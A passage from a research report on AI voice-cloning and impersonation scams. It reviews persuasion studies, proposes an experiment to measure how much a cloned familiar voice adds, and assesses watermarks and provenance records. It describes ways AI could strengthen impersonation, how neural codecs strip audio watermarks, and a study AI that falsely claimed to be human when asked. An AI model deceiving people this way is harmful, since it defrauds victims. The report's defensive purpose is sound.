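| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
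| 43 of the debaters, after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. It averaged 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' length and speed, it was no more persuasive than the coached debaters (difference of 0.0 points, 95% interval −1.7 to 1.6). It also made fewer checkable claims per conversation, about 12 instead of 37. Across the human and AI groups, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, but the number of accurate claims accounted for only 75%, so false claims seem to have helped too.

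This advantage may largely disappear in a phone call. At an ordinary speaking rate of about 150 words a minute, a 294-word reply takes two minutes to say, and a human caller can talk just as fast. A caller posing as a daughter sobbing about a car accident also can't plausibly recite 37 checkable claims. Spoken conversations with AI can still change opinions. In *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026), 616 people talked aloud with a model about feminism, and their opinions became more favourable even when the model had no instruction to take a side. The model flattered and accommodated almost everyone, which affected how people experienced the conversation but was not associated with how far their opinions moved.

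Changing a victim's opinion doesn't help a scammer unless the victim also acts. In the fourth experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had long raised money for the charity increased donations by 6.6% of the bonus, and the AI increased them by 21.3%, a gap of 14.7 percentage points. (Clark, in *Import AI 462*, gives a gap of 10.8 points, from an earlier version of the paper.) The sums were tiny, and neither effect was detectable in a new donation decision about four and a half months later, though a scammer needs the effect to last only until the victim has sent the money.

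Changing someone's opinion and getting them to act also seem to require different techniques. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had models ask people to sign real petitions, which raised signing by 12.8 points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. Supplying facts about the issue was among the best ways to change attitudes but the worst of eight ways to get signatures. The increase in signing came mostly from people who already supported the cause. A mother who gets a scam call about her daughter resembles those supporters, because she already wants to help and the caller only has to get her to act.

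### What a known sender is worth

All these persuaders were strangers to their audience. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that AI's advantage may not extend to persuaders whom people already know and trust, and there is evidence that a known sender can matter a great deal. *Unpacking Spear Phishing Susceptibility* cites an early field experiment in which Jagatic and colleagues sent people a fraudulent email. Without a cloned voice or a conversation, the email succeeded with 16% of recipients when the sender was unknown and 72% when it seemed to come from a friend.

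Messages from real friends can also be effective. Columbia University's *Friend-to-Friend Texting Increases Voter Turnout* reports that reminders people sent their friends through a mobile app raised the friends' turnout in the 2018 US midterm elections by about 8 percentage points. Northeastern University (2026) describes another study of the same elections, in which text messages raised turnout by only 0.25 points. The comparison is rough because the two studies reached different people with different messages. The estimate for friends is also imprecise: *A Digital Field Experiment Reveals Large Effects of Friend-to-Friend Texting on Voter Turnout* gives an interval from 1.2 to 15.3 points.

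### Trust cues and seven possible additions

Ashraf sorts the cues that make a false identity believable into five categories. Biometric-like cues are familiar voices and faces. Institutional cues include job titles and approval procedures, and contextual cues are details such as the name of a current project. Social-proof cues come from other people who appear to accept the request. Provenance cues concern where a message or file came from, and an attacker can forge them or make them ambiguous.

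The categories are useful labels, but Ashraf's claims about their effects are a model that no controlled experiment has tested. Ashraf has coded only one incident, the Arup fraud. A graph shows the time for checking shrinking with every change of channel, but it illustrates a hypothesis and contains no measurements. Ashraf also ranks biometric-like cues as the most powerful because people are bad at detecting deepfakes, although being fooled by a deepfake is only one step towards paying.

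More capable models could add to an impersonation in at least seven ways. Three of these match none of Ashraf's categories of cues, because those categories cover evidence of identity and not skill in conversation.

| Possible addition | Nearest trust cue | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing whom to imitate | Contextual | Shown for emails from a friend; picking the most effective person is conjecture |
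| Long conversation in character | None | Shown for an invented stranger; a short step for a real person |
| Recalling shared history | Contextual | A short step with stolen messages; conjecture without them |
| Adjusting to doubt | None | Shown for a stranger, in a few conversations |
| Several false identities | Social proof | Shown for openly artificial agents; a short step for copies of known people |
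| Faint resemblance | Biometric-like | Conjecture in conversation |
| Many attempts at once | None | Shown for strangers; a short step for relatives |

More capable models could use personal data to choose whom to imitate. This could help them much more than using the data to word their arguments, as the 56-point effect of a friend's name suggests. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 people and found that tailoring the conversation to the individual added only 0.43 points. The scam victims whom Zhang and colleagues interviewed checked less often when they knew the supposed speaker only moderately well, so a model might succeed more often by imitating a senior colleague than a daughter.

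**Staying in character.** *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) compared AI and humans in a simulated romance scam. For seven days, 22 people exchanged WhatsApp messages with two partners they believed were human, one of whom was an AI. On the last day, each partner asked them to install a harmless app. About ten people (46%) complied with the AI's request and four (18%) with the human's. The partners recommended different apps, and the human partners had only six hours of training, so the AI's skill may not explain the whole gap. However, participants sent the AI 70–80% of their messages.

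Ashraf cites these figures as evidence for synthetic trust, but the AI posed as an invented stranger and used only text. The experiment therefore shows what conversation can achieve without a familiar identity. The AI also avoided the hardest part of impersonating a real person, because there was no real person to compare it with.

**Recalling shared history.** The AI worked from daily summaries of its earlier chats. It still forgot one participant's name and introduced itself to someone twice, but people accepted excuses such as "Sorry, I am so forgetful today." Those excuses work for a new acquaintance but not for someone posing as a daughter. A more capable model could avoid personal questions more smoothly, but it would still lack the answers, so a stolen message archive would help an impersonator more than a better model.

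**Adjusting to doubt.** One participant asked the AI whether it was using AI to answer her. It replied that it was typing between work projects, and she believed it. Nearly everyone who voiced doubts came to believe their partner was human. The study had no version of the AI that ignored doubts, so it can't show how much the reassurance contributed. A mother who doubts her daughter's voice may ask for proof, which a friendly explanation doesn't provide.

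More capable models could coordinate several identities. In *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, Song, Tan and colleagues (2024) had 94 people discuss social issues with one, three or five AI agents that presented the same arguments. Three agents changed people's opinions more than one agent did. Five did no better than three, and more people moved away from the agents' position.

An AI companion that pretends to be persuaded may also influence people less than one that pretends to resist. In *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025), people heard arguments about their eating habits alongside an AI companion that either gave in or held out. After an icebreaker conversation, people whose companion gave in changed their attitudes by 0.625 more than people whose companion held out. But they did not change significantly more than people with no companion, who changed 0.358 more than people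 whose companion held out. The clearer result is therefore that a sceptical companion makes people harder to persuade.

According to Ashraf, the video conference in the Arup fraud consisted of pre-recorded deepfakes. Deepfakes that could answer questions and back each other up would be harder to expose. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) describes groups of AI agents that have persistent identities and memories, coordinate with each other and adapt to replies. The paper presents the harm such groups could do to democracy as a projection.

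**Blending in a faint resemblance.** A model could pose as a salesman whose face or voice slightly resembles that of a customer's late father, rather than as the father himself. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) proposes a related tactic, in which operators combine identity cues so that an invented persona seems to belong to the audience's own group. The experiments with blended photographs make an effect plausible but probably small, and nobody has tested for one in a conversation. An advantage over full impersonation would be that the customer has nobody to phone to expose the lie, because the salesman doesn't claim to be anyone he knows.

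**Making many attempts.** Models held more than 6,000 persuasive conversations in the first two experiments by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues. An operator could also learn from the results. In their 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues used 56,283 conversations to train software that predicted which of at least 12 possible replies would persuade best. Choosing replies this way increased persuasion by 2.3 points for two open models but only about 0.6 for commercial ones. An impersonator, though, would need a voice sample and family details for every target.

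### Add, multiply or saturate

A familiar identity and a skilled conversation might each raise compliance, but no experiment has varied both. Suppose, using invented rates, that 4% of people comply when a stranger reads an ordinary script, 12% when they hear the same script in a relative's voice, and 8% when the stranger is a skilled talker. The compliance rate for a skilled talker using the relative's voice would depend on how the two effects interact.

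| Assumption | Calculation | Joint rate | What skill adds to the relative's voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The effects add up | 4% + 8 points + 4 points | 16% | 4 points |
| The effects multiply | 4% × 3 × 2 | 24% | 12 points |
| The effects saturate | The larger of 12% and 8% | 12% | Nothing |

The highest joint rate is twice the lowest, but the last column varies much more. For a scammer who already has the voice clone and makes 1,000 calls, the better model adds 40, 120 or 0 victims.

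The effects would multiply if identity and skill worked at different steps. Assume that people who reject the caller never pay, so that

compliance rate = share who accept the caller × share of those who then act

Suppose 20% of people believe a stranger and 20% of those then act on the request, so 4% act overall. If imitating a relative's voice raises the share who believe the caller to 60%, the overall rate becomes 12%. If more skilled persuasion instead raises the share of those who then act to 40%, the overall rate becomes 8%. With both changes, it becomes 24% (60% × 40%).

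Combining impersonation with skilled conversation would add little if both worked on the same people. A parent who would pay on hearing her child cry doesn't need a skilled conversation as well. The petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues provide some evidence of this. The two best single techniques raised signing by 21.2 and 20.6 points, a total of 41.8, but a model free to combine all seven techniques raised it by only 23.7. However, the techniques had to fit into one short conversation, and none of them changed who seemed to be speaking. High starting rates also limit any gain. The rate in the email experiment was already 72%, so even a perfect conversation could add only 28 points.

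The joint rate could also fall below the rate for the voice alone, because every extra minute gives the listener another chance to notice a mistake. If a third of the 12% who would pay after a few seconds noticed a wrong detail in a longer conversation, only 8% would pay.

In a family-emergency call, more capable models seem more likely to add little to the impersonation, or even weaken it, because the victim acts largely out of fear and the supposed relative says little. They could more plausibly multiply its effect in a fraud that lasts for days, such as one in which a false executive prepares an employee to make a transfer, because the conversation has time to establish a reason to act.

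### The argument over superpersuasion

Superpersuasion is the idea that an AI could persuade people far more effectively than any human can, perhaps even to act against their own interests. In the first two experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, which used text conversations about policy questions, no individual human was estimated to be more persuasive than the AI. Among people who initially opposed a position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to humans, depending on the group. But about half of the opponents still did not change sides, and the effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers asked again five to ten months later.

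Sceptics expect persuasion to have a low ceiling. Extra intelligence might add little, just as a perfect player of noughts and crosses can't beat a competent child. In the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, training a model with ten times as much computing power made it only about 1.6 points more persuasive. *Risks from AI persuasion*, an older essay, adds an evolutionary argument. People who were easy to manipulate would have fared badly, so we shouldn't expect strangers to have simple ways to change what others do.

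That argument applies to people we have no reason to trust, but an impersonator poses as someone we do trust. Evolution is unlikely to have made parents slow to respond to a crying child. The computing figure also leaves out other ways to improve a model. Two versions of GPT-4o, which the researchers treated as equal in scale, differed by 3.5 points because of later training. The essay itself argues that friends and partners probably influence people much more than brief campaigns do. It also argues that the main limit on such influence is the time available for personal conversation, and AI removes much of that limit.

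Close relatives know things that an impersonator doesn't, and greater intelligence doesn't supply that knowledge. This is probably the strongest reason to doubt that more capable models would be much better at impersonating them in long conversations. An impersonator can get around the problem by keeping the call short, stealing the information, or posing as someone the target knows less well. But a short call leaves little room for skill, and a distant acquaintance can't ask for as much as a daughter can.

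People may also grow more suspicious as copies become common. Hackenburg and colleagues note that labelling messages as AI-generated has not been found to make them less persuasive, but this is weak evidence against that concern here, because a daughter's plea, unlike an argument, depends on who is speaking. Greater conversational skill might offset some of the suspicion. In the invented example, if suspicion halved acceptance of the relative's voice from 60% to 30%, compliance with the ordinary script would fall from 12% to 6%. A skilled conversation would bring it back to 12% if the effects multiply.

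Finally, low cost may matter more than skill because it allows more calls. In the invented example, skill at most doubles the number of victims, while making ten times as many calls multiplies it by ten. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that online messages differ much more in how many people they reach than in how persuasive they are. But volume is less useful against a company where only a few people can authorise a large transfer, because repeated attempts would raise the alarm.

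Romance-scam operations already assign building trust and getting the money to different people. In one compound division that Gressel and colleagues examined, 87% of the staff made first contact with victims and built up their trust. The researchers interviewed 145 insiders, most of them trafficked into the work, who said that senior specialists then took over to get the money because a mistake at that point could waste weeks of work. The insiders said that cost was the main barrier to automation because forced labour was still cheaper than AI.

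## How to measure the capability

An experiment could show whether the persuasive effects of a familiar voice and skilled conversation add up, amplify each other or level off when combined. The companies that build the most capable models test them for manipulation, but mostly in text and without having them imitate anyone the audience knows.

### What developers test now

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines critical capability levels, thresholds above which a model could contribute to severe harm unless the company adds safeguards. A model reaches the level for harmful manipulation if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and this could reasonably be expected to cause additional harm on a severe scale. Google measures the additional harm against a world without generative AI. It introduced the category in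 September 2025, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), and still calls it exploratory. Google also has a lower threshold, for harm that is significant but not severe, but only for chemical, biological and nuclear threats. A model might therefore help criminals defraud many families without reaching any level in the framework.

Google DeepMind tested its Gemini 3 Pro model in nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*). Participants discussed a public policy, an investment or a dietary supplement with the model, which had a hidden instruction to favour one side. With some participants, the model was also instructed to use manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear or false urgency. A comparison group read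 one-sided cards instead. The model was most effective on investments and least effective on supplements. All the conversations were in writing, and the model did not pose as anyone the participants knew. The company said it would study audio, video and images next (King, 2026, *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*).

In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, which it uses to decide what safeguards a model needs before release. Its recent models had already reached "medium" risk for persuasion, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that the company now tracks a capability only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. It handles persuasion through rules for how its models behave, limits on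 political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

A call in a cloned voice meets some of those criteria, since the threat is plausible and victims rarely recover the money. But this kind of scam existed before voice cloning, and each loss is small for a framework concerned with severe harm. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that persuasion was no longer even a subject for research under the framework. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now treat persuasion as an issue for society and regulators. The decision on persuasion appears to stand, since OpenAI was still using the framework in August 2026, when its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) warned about an upcoming model's hacking abilities.

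Anthropic publishes its test results in system cards, which accompany new models. The July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 introduced a test of longer conversations about elections. That card and the one for Mythos 5.1 also cover whether a model can run an influence operation by itself. *Agentic Influence Campaigns* describes this test. The model receives tools for a simulated social media platform, where it has to get past moderators and opponents, and one task is a campaign to discourage people from voting. No real person reads the posts. Anthropic uses a version of the model with less training to refuse harmful requests, so the test measures ability and not safeguards. The company also looks for scams that misuse its models after release. Anthropic (2026) lists fraud among seven kinds of harmful activity that it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

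The *Code of Practice* (2025) from the European Union's AI Office is voluntary, but companies that sign it must assess their most advanced general-purpose models for harmful manipulation. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, this is one of four risks that signatories must always assess. The code defines harmful manipulation as the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" aimed at large numbers of people or at those who make important decisions. Thousands of automated calls might meet that definition, as might one call to a minister in a colleague's voice, but a single call to a mother would not.

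Signatories to the code must use state-of-the-art tests in every medium relevant to the risk, and draw out a model's abilities at least as well as a likely criminal could. For a model that speaks, this arguably requires a test with speech, though the code doesn't prescribe one. Signatories must also bring in independent evaluators, with a few exceptions. The code probably wouldn't cover a company that sells only voice cloning, because its product isn't a general-purpose model.

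None of these companies' tests uses a cloned voice or measures how convincingly a model imitates a particular person.

### What each kind of test misses

Developers can ask a model to impersonate someone and count how often it refuses. This takes minutes and needs no participants, but the result depends heavily on the wording. A model may refuse to write "a scam text from Emma to her mother" but agree to write a text in which Emma tells her mother about her new phone number. People also have legitimate reasons to request the second text, so a model that always refused such requests would be less useful without being much safer.

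How often a model manipulates is also a poor measure of whether it succeeds. In the policy studies by Akbulut and colleagues, 30.3% of the model's replies contained a manipulative technique when it was instructed to use one, and 8.8% when it was not. But the model was about equally effective at changing participants' beliefs and getting them to act with or without those instructions. Conversations with appeals to fear or guilt were associated with less change. These appeals may not have been the cause, because the model could have turned to them when participants were already resisting.

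A second method is to rate the accuracy of an imitation. Software can calculate how closely a cloned voice matches the original. For writing, researchers can mix real messages with generated ones and ask friends to pick out the real ones. These tests are hard to run at scale when the person imitated is not a public figure. Akbulut and colleagues could check a language model's detection of manipulative techniques against 5,401 ratings from crowd workers because most people can recognise an appeal to guilt, but only a few people know what a particular woman calls her mother. People also may not trust an accurate imitation, as was the case with students who recognised their lecturer's cloned voice.

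A developer can also have a second model play the victim, such as a retired teacher, and run thousands of scam calls overnight without upsetting anyone. But Akbulut and colleagues found more manipulative techniques in conversations with simulated participants than in those with real ones, probably because the simulated ones behaved differently. Simulated victims can therefore distort the measurement of the model's own behaviour. They also can't show how a familiar voice affects someone, because a simulated mother has no memories of a daughter. They are more useful for rehearsals. Before a model speaks to a real person, for example, developers can check whether it tends to invent a car accident.

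Only tests on real people show whether anyone changes a belief or takes an action, and the two should be measured separately. In two experiments with 14,779 people, Hackenburg and colleagues found no evidence that AI's effects on attitudes were correlated with its effects on behaviour. Similarly, in the DeepMind studies on policy, the model changed beliefs and made people more willing to sign a petition, but had no significant effect on whether they gave up money for the cause.

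### A design that isolates the source effect

Researchers could recruit pairs of people who know each other well, clone one person's voice and use it to call the other. The seven pairs in *You Creep! It Really Worked!* show that people will agree to this. To measure the effect of the familiar voice, a larger study would need to randomly assign people to get a call in either a familiar or an unfamiliar voice.

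| | Fixed script | Live model | Human impersonator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known voice | A | B | C |
| Unknown voice | D | E | F |

If each letter stands for a group's compliance rate,

source effect with a script = A − D

source effect with a live model = B − E

interaction = (B − E) − (A − D)

The interaction shows whether the familiar voice helps more or less when the conversation is better. B − C shows whether the model does better than a person using the same voice.

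The unknown voice should also be a clone, made from a volunteer in another pair and matched for sex, age and accent. Each clone would then be familiar to one listener and unfamiliar to another, so differences in audio quality would cancel out. All calls should come from the same unfamiliar number, since seeing a daughter's name on the screen would itself influence the listener.

The caller needs a line that would sound natural in either the daughter's voice or a stranger's, such as "Hi, sorry, I'm in a rush. Could you read me the code on the letter from the study?" This leaves the voice as the only evidence of who is calling. Two more groups could hear the same request with the daughter's name added, one group in her voice and the other in a stranger's. Comparing the two groups that hear a stranger would show how much claiming to be the daughter increases compliance when the voice doesn't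 support the claim.

A live model needs the same facts about the family in both conditions, and its instructions should not reveal whose voice it has. Otherwise it might write differently when it has the daughter's voice than when it has a stranger's. The conversations will still differ, because a mother will ask her apparent daughter things she wouldn't ask a stranger. B − E therefore includes the effect of the listener's reactions, while A − D holds the message fixed.

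The human impersonator would speak through software that converts their voice into the clone, with the same facts and time limit as the model. This person should be skilled at persuasion, so an experienced telephone salesperson would be a fairer opponent for the model than a student. In one of their comparisons with AI, Hackenburg and colleagues used professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers. The human in this design still uses an AI voice. To estimate what AI adds in total, as Google's definition requires, the researchers would need another group that heard an actor with no clone, as victims did before the technology existed.

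### How many people it needs

Suppose that 10% of people comply with the unknown voice and 15% with the known one. The usual standards are a 5% significance level and 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. These correspond to the values 1.96 and 0.84 in the formula

people per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

With p₁ = 0.10 and p₂ = 0.15, the formula gives 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.1275) / 0.0025, or about 682 people per group. Another common version gives 686, so a sensible target is roughly 690 per group, or 1,380 in all.

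Detecting an interaction of 5 percentage points takes about four times as many people as detecting a difference of the same size between two groups. The interaction combines four compliance rates instead of two, which doubles the variance of the estimate and therefore the number of people needed in each group, to 1,380. There are also four groups instead of two, so the total is 5,520.

This report earlier used invented rates of 4% for a stranger with a script, 12% for a relative's voice and 8% for a skilled stranger to illustrate adding, multiplying and saturating effects. These examples show how much the answer depends on what researchers expect to find.

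| If the effects | Rate with both | Interaction | People in the four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add up | 16% | 0 points | – |
| Multiply | 24% | 8 points | about 2,000 |
| Saturate | 12% | −4 points | about 6,300 |

An experiment with 2,000 people would probably detect multiplication but could easily miss saturation, so finding no significant interaction would not show that the effects simply add up.

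These totals leave out people who don't answer the phone, because the voice can't have influenced them. But researchers must count people who hang up on hearing the voice as not complying, or an unconvincing voice will seem more convincing than it is.

Human impersonators create a further problem because each makes many calls. If ten people make 69 calls each, the 690 results partly reflect those ten people's individual skill. The usual correction is

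effective number of calls = calls / [1 + (calls per person − 1) × r]

where r is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between callers. Even if r is only 0.01, the 690 calls carry as much information as about 411 independent ones. More impersonators making fewer calls each would help.

Recruitment would probably be the hardest part, since every person called needs someone they know to volunteer a voice, which means 5,520 volunteers for the four main groups. A first study could compare only A and D, the known and unknown voices with a fixed script. It would need 1,380 pairs and measure the source effect directly. If that effect were tiny, the larger experiment might not be worth running.

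### What to count as compliance

Small real payments are a better measure than asking people what they would do. Asking is cheap and safe, but nothing happens to people if their answers are wrong. Akbulut and colleagues let participants in the policy studies donate part of a bonus (£3 in Britain) to an organisation that shared their view. The organisation was invented, but the participants believed the money was at stake.

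In a study using phone calls, researchers could give each participant a code worth £5, which the participant can redeem at the end of the study unless someone else uses it first. A participant who reads the code to the caller loses the £5 but reveals no personal information. The request also resembles scams in which impostors pose as officials and ask for authentication codes.

A £5 loss is very different from $15,000 in bail. Many people might hand over a few pounds without thinking but check before paying more, so the experiment could overestimate compliance with large demands. It could also underestimate compliance, because real scammers can use fear and the researchers can't. Running the test with codes worth £2 and £20 would at least show whether the source effect shrinks as the sum grows.

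The researchers should also record whether participants try to check who is calling, for example by phoning their relative. In the calls to Brightwell and Del Mastro, contact with the real daughter ended the fraud. Before revealing the deception, the researchers should ask participants who they thought was speaking, to distinguish those who believed the voice but refused anyway from those who never believed it. If the researchers ask afterwards, some people will claim that they knew all along.

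### Consent and debriefing

The volunteer who supplies the voice can know almost everything in advance, including the script, the limits on what a live model may say, and when the researchers will delete the clone. The volunteer also has to agree to let strangers hear the clone, since each clone serves as the unfamiliar voice for another participant.

Researchers can't warn a participant that a copy of her daughter's voice will phone on Tuesday, because she would then know the call was fake. Tu and colleagues therefore called university staff who didn't know about the study. A less intrusive method is to ask participants in advance to consent to unspecified deception. Some weeks before the call, researchers tell them that the study may mislead them, possibly through a caller who isn't who they seem to be, but don't say when or how. Anyone who dislikes the idea can decline.

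This consent affects the results, because the people who decline may be the most cautious and those who remain will be more suspicious than usual. Figueiredo and colleagues found that warnings could more than halve the share of people who disclosed information to their automated caller. A longer gap between consent and call should reduce the suspicion, but the measured compliance rates will probably still be too low. The measured source effect could be too large or too small, since suspicious participants might dismiss strangers but still listen to a daughter, or they might examine the daughter's voice most closely.

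Even if participants consent, the script should contain no accident, arrest or kidnapping, so the experiment can't measure the combined effect of fear and a familiar voice. A live model is riskier than a script because it might invent an emergency to get the code. A researcher should listen to each live call and be able to end it immediately.

Akbulut and colleagues debriefed their participants with a video, written information and a compulsory comprehension quiz. A phone study should start its debriefing during the call itself, so that a mother who hears her daughter's voice imitated isn't left worrying about her. But someone who has just learned that a voice was fake has little reason to believe a stranger who claims to be a researcher. The consent form could therefore name the debriefer and give a number to call, and the real daughter could phone straight afterwards. Participants should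 also receive the full £5 whatever they did, and be free to withdraw their data.

Some harm could outlast the debriefing. A mother might hesitate the next time her daughter really needs help, or resent her for taking part. The researchers should contact both of them again after a month, and the ethics committee should decide in advance how much lasting distress would stop the study.

### Separate rules for the bereaved

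No study should place an undisclosed call in a dead person's voice. The person imitated can't consent, and researchers would have to tell the listener again, during the debriefing, that someone they love is dead. When a call imitates a living volunteer, researchers should confirm shortly beforehand that the volunteer is still alive and well. In a study with thousands of volunteers, a few could die or fall seriously ill during the several weeks before their calls, and without this check their relatives would still hear from the imitated voice.

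An experiment could measure how much more persuasive advice is when it comes from a griefbot, a chatbot that simulates a dead person. People who already use a griefbot could receive the same harmless advice, such as which of two charities to support, from either their griefbot or an ordinary chatbot. The difference in how many people follow the advice would be the effect of the source. Both chatbots would say that they are software, so the study would not need to deceive participants about who is speaking.

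Recently bereaved people need protection even in a disclosed study. Researchers could exclude anyone who has lost a close relative within the past year, screen the others for prolonged grief, and have a counsellor available. They should also agree with each participant beforehand on how the simulation will end, because switching it off could feel like another loss. The study would then leave out the people a griefbot might influence most, so a reassuring result would not apply to them.

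### What to publish and what to hold back

Google DeepMind released everything needed to repeat its studies. That was reasonable for conversations about invented investment funds, but a working kit for calling people in their relatives' voices would be useful to criminals. Researchers could safely publish the design, consent forms, analysis plan, and compliance rates with their margins of error. A scammer gains little from learning that a familiar voice raises compliance by 5 percentage points, since scammers can already see what works from their own calls. A bank or phone company could use the figure to decide which calls to warn customers about.

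The researchers should withhold the cloned voices, the recordings, the software that links the model to the phone line, and any instructions that got around a model's refusals. They should also withhold the most successful conversations, which scammers could use to train themselves and their software. Other scientists still need a way to check the findings. Akbulut and colleagues, for example, had to adjust some of their results after finding an error in their data filtering. An independent team could rerun the analysis on anonymised results, and approved researchers could examine the transcripts under supervision.

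The AI Office's code similarly separates what companies report from what they publish. Signatories send the office their relevant test results, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each test, but may publish only a summary with sensitive details removed. When outside evaluators test a model after its release, the company can normally delay publication of their findings by no more than 30 business days. It can ask for longer if the findings would make the risk materially worse, which might be the case if they included a tested script for imitating someone's daughter.

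## Watermarks, provenance records, detectors and code words

Most safeguards against impersonation help people tell whether a voice or video really comes from the person it seems to come from. They are useful only when the audience doesn't already know. A widower who talks to a griefbot of his wife knows that it is software, so he would learn nothing from a label or watermark. Judge Lang also knew that AI had produced the Pelkey video. Whether the caller is genuine matters a great deal in a scam call, but the safeguards check different things, and each depends on different people taking part.

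| Safeguard | What it checks | Who has to take part |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance record | Whether signed information attached to a file is intact | Whoever makes the file, and every service that passes it on |
| Watermark | Whether a particular company's software generated the sound | That company, and the recipient's phone or app |
| Consent check | Whether the owner of a voice agreed to a clone | The voice-cloning company |
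| Detector | Whether the sound resembles known synthetic speech | The recipient's phone, app or phone company |
| Number authentication | Whether the caller may use the number displayed | The phone companies at both ends |
| Code word or call-back | Whether the caller is the relative | The family |

### Provenance records

A provenance record is signed information attached to a file, describing who made it and how. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which draws on earlier projects by Adobe, the BBC and Microsoft. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the record lists the file's origin, later edits and any use of AI. The camera or program that creates the file calculates a checksum, a short code that changes if someone alters the file, and signs everything with a secret key. A viewer's software recalculates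 the checksum and looks up the signer. C2PA (2025) describes lists of trusted signers for this lookup, and a separate list of trusted services that certify when someone signed.

A valid record does not show that the content is true. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), a critique of the standard, finds that it makes only two security claims. Software can detect tampering with the record, and it can detect changes to the file, except in parts that the record leaves out of the check. Golkar could have attached a valid record to its video of Suharto. Voters would have learned that the party made the video with AI, which its deputy chairman also said, but not whom Suharto would have supported.

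A file can also lack a provenance record, because making one is optional and screenshots, re-encoding and most uploads remove it. A file without a record could therefore be a fake, a photograph from an older camera, or a genuine video that someone shared through an app. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) argues that a missing record would be a reason for suspicion only if nearly all content, real or synthetic, carried one.

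Combining methods helps, though not always. For *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026), Microsoft researchers modelled 60 combinations of provenance records, watermarks and fingerprints, which are compact descriptions used to match a file against a database. The Decoder reports that only 20 of the combinations allowed high confidence. All 20 required either an intact record that matched the content or a watermark that led to such a record in storage. (The researchers counted combinations and not files, so this doesn't mean that a third of real files would pass.)

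A provenance record does almost nothing on a phone call. Suppose a scammer generates a daughter's voice with a service that attaches a record to its audio, as ElevenLabs has said it does, according to Biometric Update. When the scammer plays the clip into a call, the phone sends only the compressed sound, and the record stays on the scammer's computer. A call from the real daughter would also arrive without a record, so the mother can't tell from its absence that the voice is fake. Version 2.3 of the standard, C2PA's *Content Credentials* (2026), extends records to live video, but Irdeto, a company that sells video security, describes this as a tool for broadcasters. A broadcaster can sign its own stream, but for signatures to work on ordinary calls, every phone company along the way would have to preserve them, and nearly every caller would need one.

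### Audio watermarks

A watermark is part of the sound itself, so it can reach the mother's phone when an attached record can't. In systems such as Meta's AudioSeal, developers train one network to add a faint signal to speech and another to detect it. During training, software distorts the marked speech, for instance by compressing it, before it reaches the second network, so the first learns to put the signal where it will survive. Google marks audio from its own models with the SynthID watermark. Finding a watermark is strong evidence that audio is AI-generated, because natural speech should hardly ever contain one by chance.

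A newer kind of compression, the neural codec, can remove audio watermarks. Ordinary compression discards some detail from a recording, but a neural codec converts the speech into a compact description and generates a new sound wave from it, as *Investigating Codec-Internal Latent Audio Watermarking for Neural Codec Robustness* (2026) explains. This is very damaging to watermarks because they have to be inaudible, and a neural codec is designed to discard whatever listeners wouldn't hear, as *Latent Audio Watermarking for Robustness to Neural Codec Resynthesis* (2026) points out. Chernin and Fetaya (2026) report in *CRAW* that existing watermarks added after generation fail under neural codecs and under software that removes background noise. Both are common in the storage and transmission of speech, so a watermark can disappear without anybody trying to remove it.

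Researchers are making progress on watermarks that survive codecs. *Latent Audio Watermarking for Robustness to Neural Codec Resynthesis* places the mark closer to the information that a codec keeps. The mark survived one widely used codec better than those of AudioSeal and another system, WavMark, but the comparison left out SynthID. Juvela (2026), in *Cross-Codec Robustness in Speech Watermarking*, found in November that robustness depends heavily on which codecs are used to train a system. Two good choices of codec produced marks with promising resistance to codecs not used in training, and with little harm to the sound. The developers tested their own methods, and a stronger mark tends to be easier to hear, so it isn't yet clear how well any of these methods would work on millions of real calls.

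Even a watermark that nothing could erase would protect people only from companies that add it. Roughly,

share of cloned calls caught = share from generators that add a mark × share of marks that survive × share of phones that check

With invented values of 60%, 80% and 50%, phones would catch 24% of cloned calls. Scammers control the first value, the share of cloned calls that carry a watermark. *Toward Accountable AI-Generated Content on Social Platforms* (2026) notes that tracing content to its creator fails when people run open-source tools on their own computers. If scammers switched to such tools to avoid watermarks, and only 10% of cloned calls still carried one, phones would catch 4%. Better watermarks can't fix that, but they would still help against careless offenders, and police with a saved voicemail could ask the voice-cloning company which customer had made it.

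### Consent checks at voice-cloning companies

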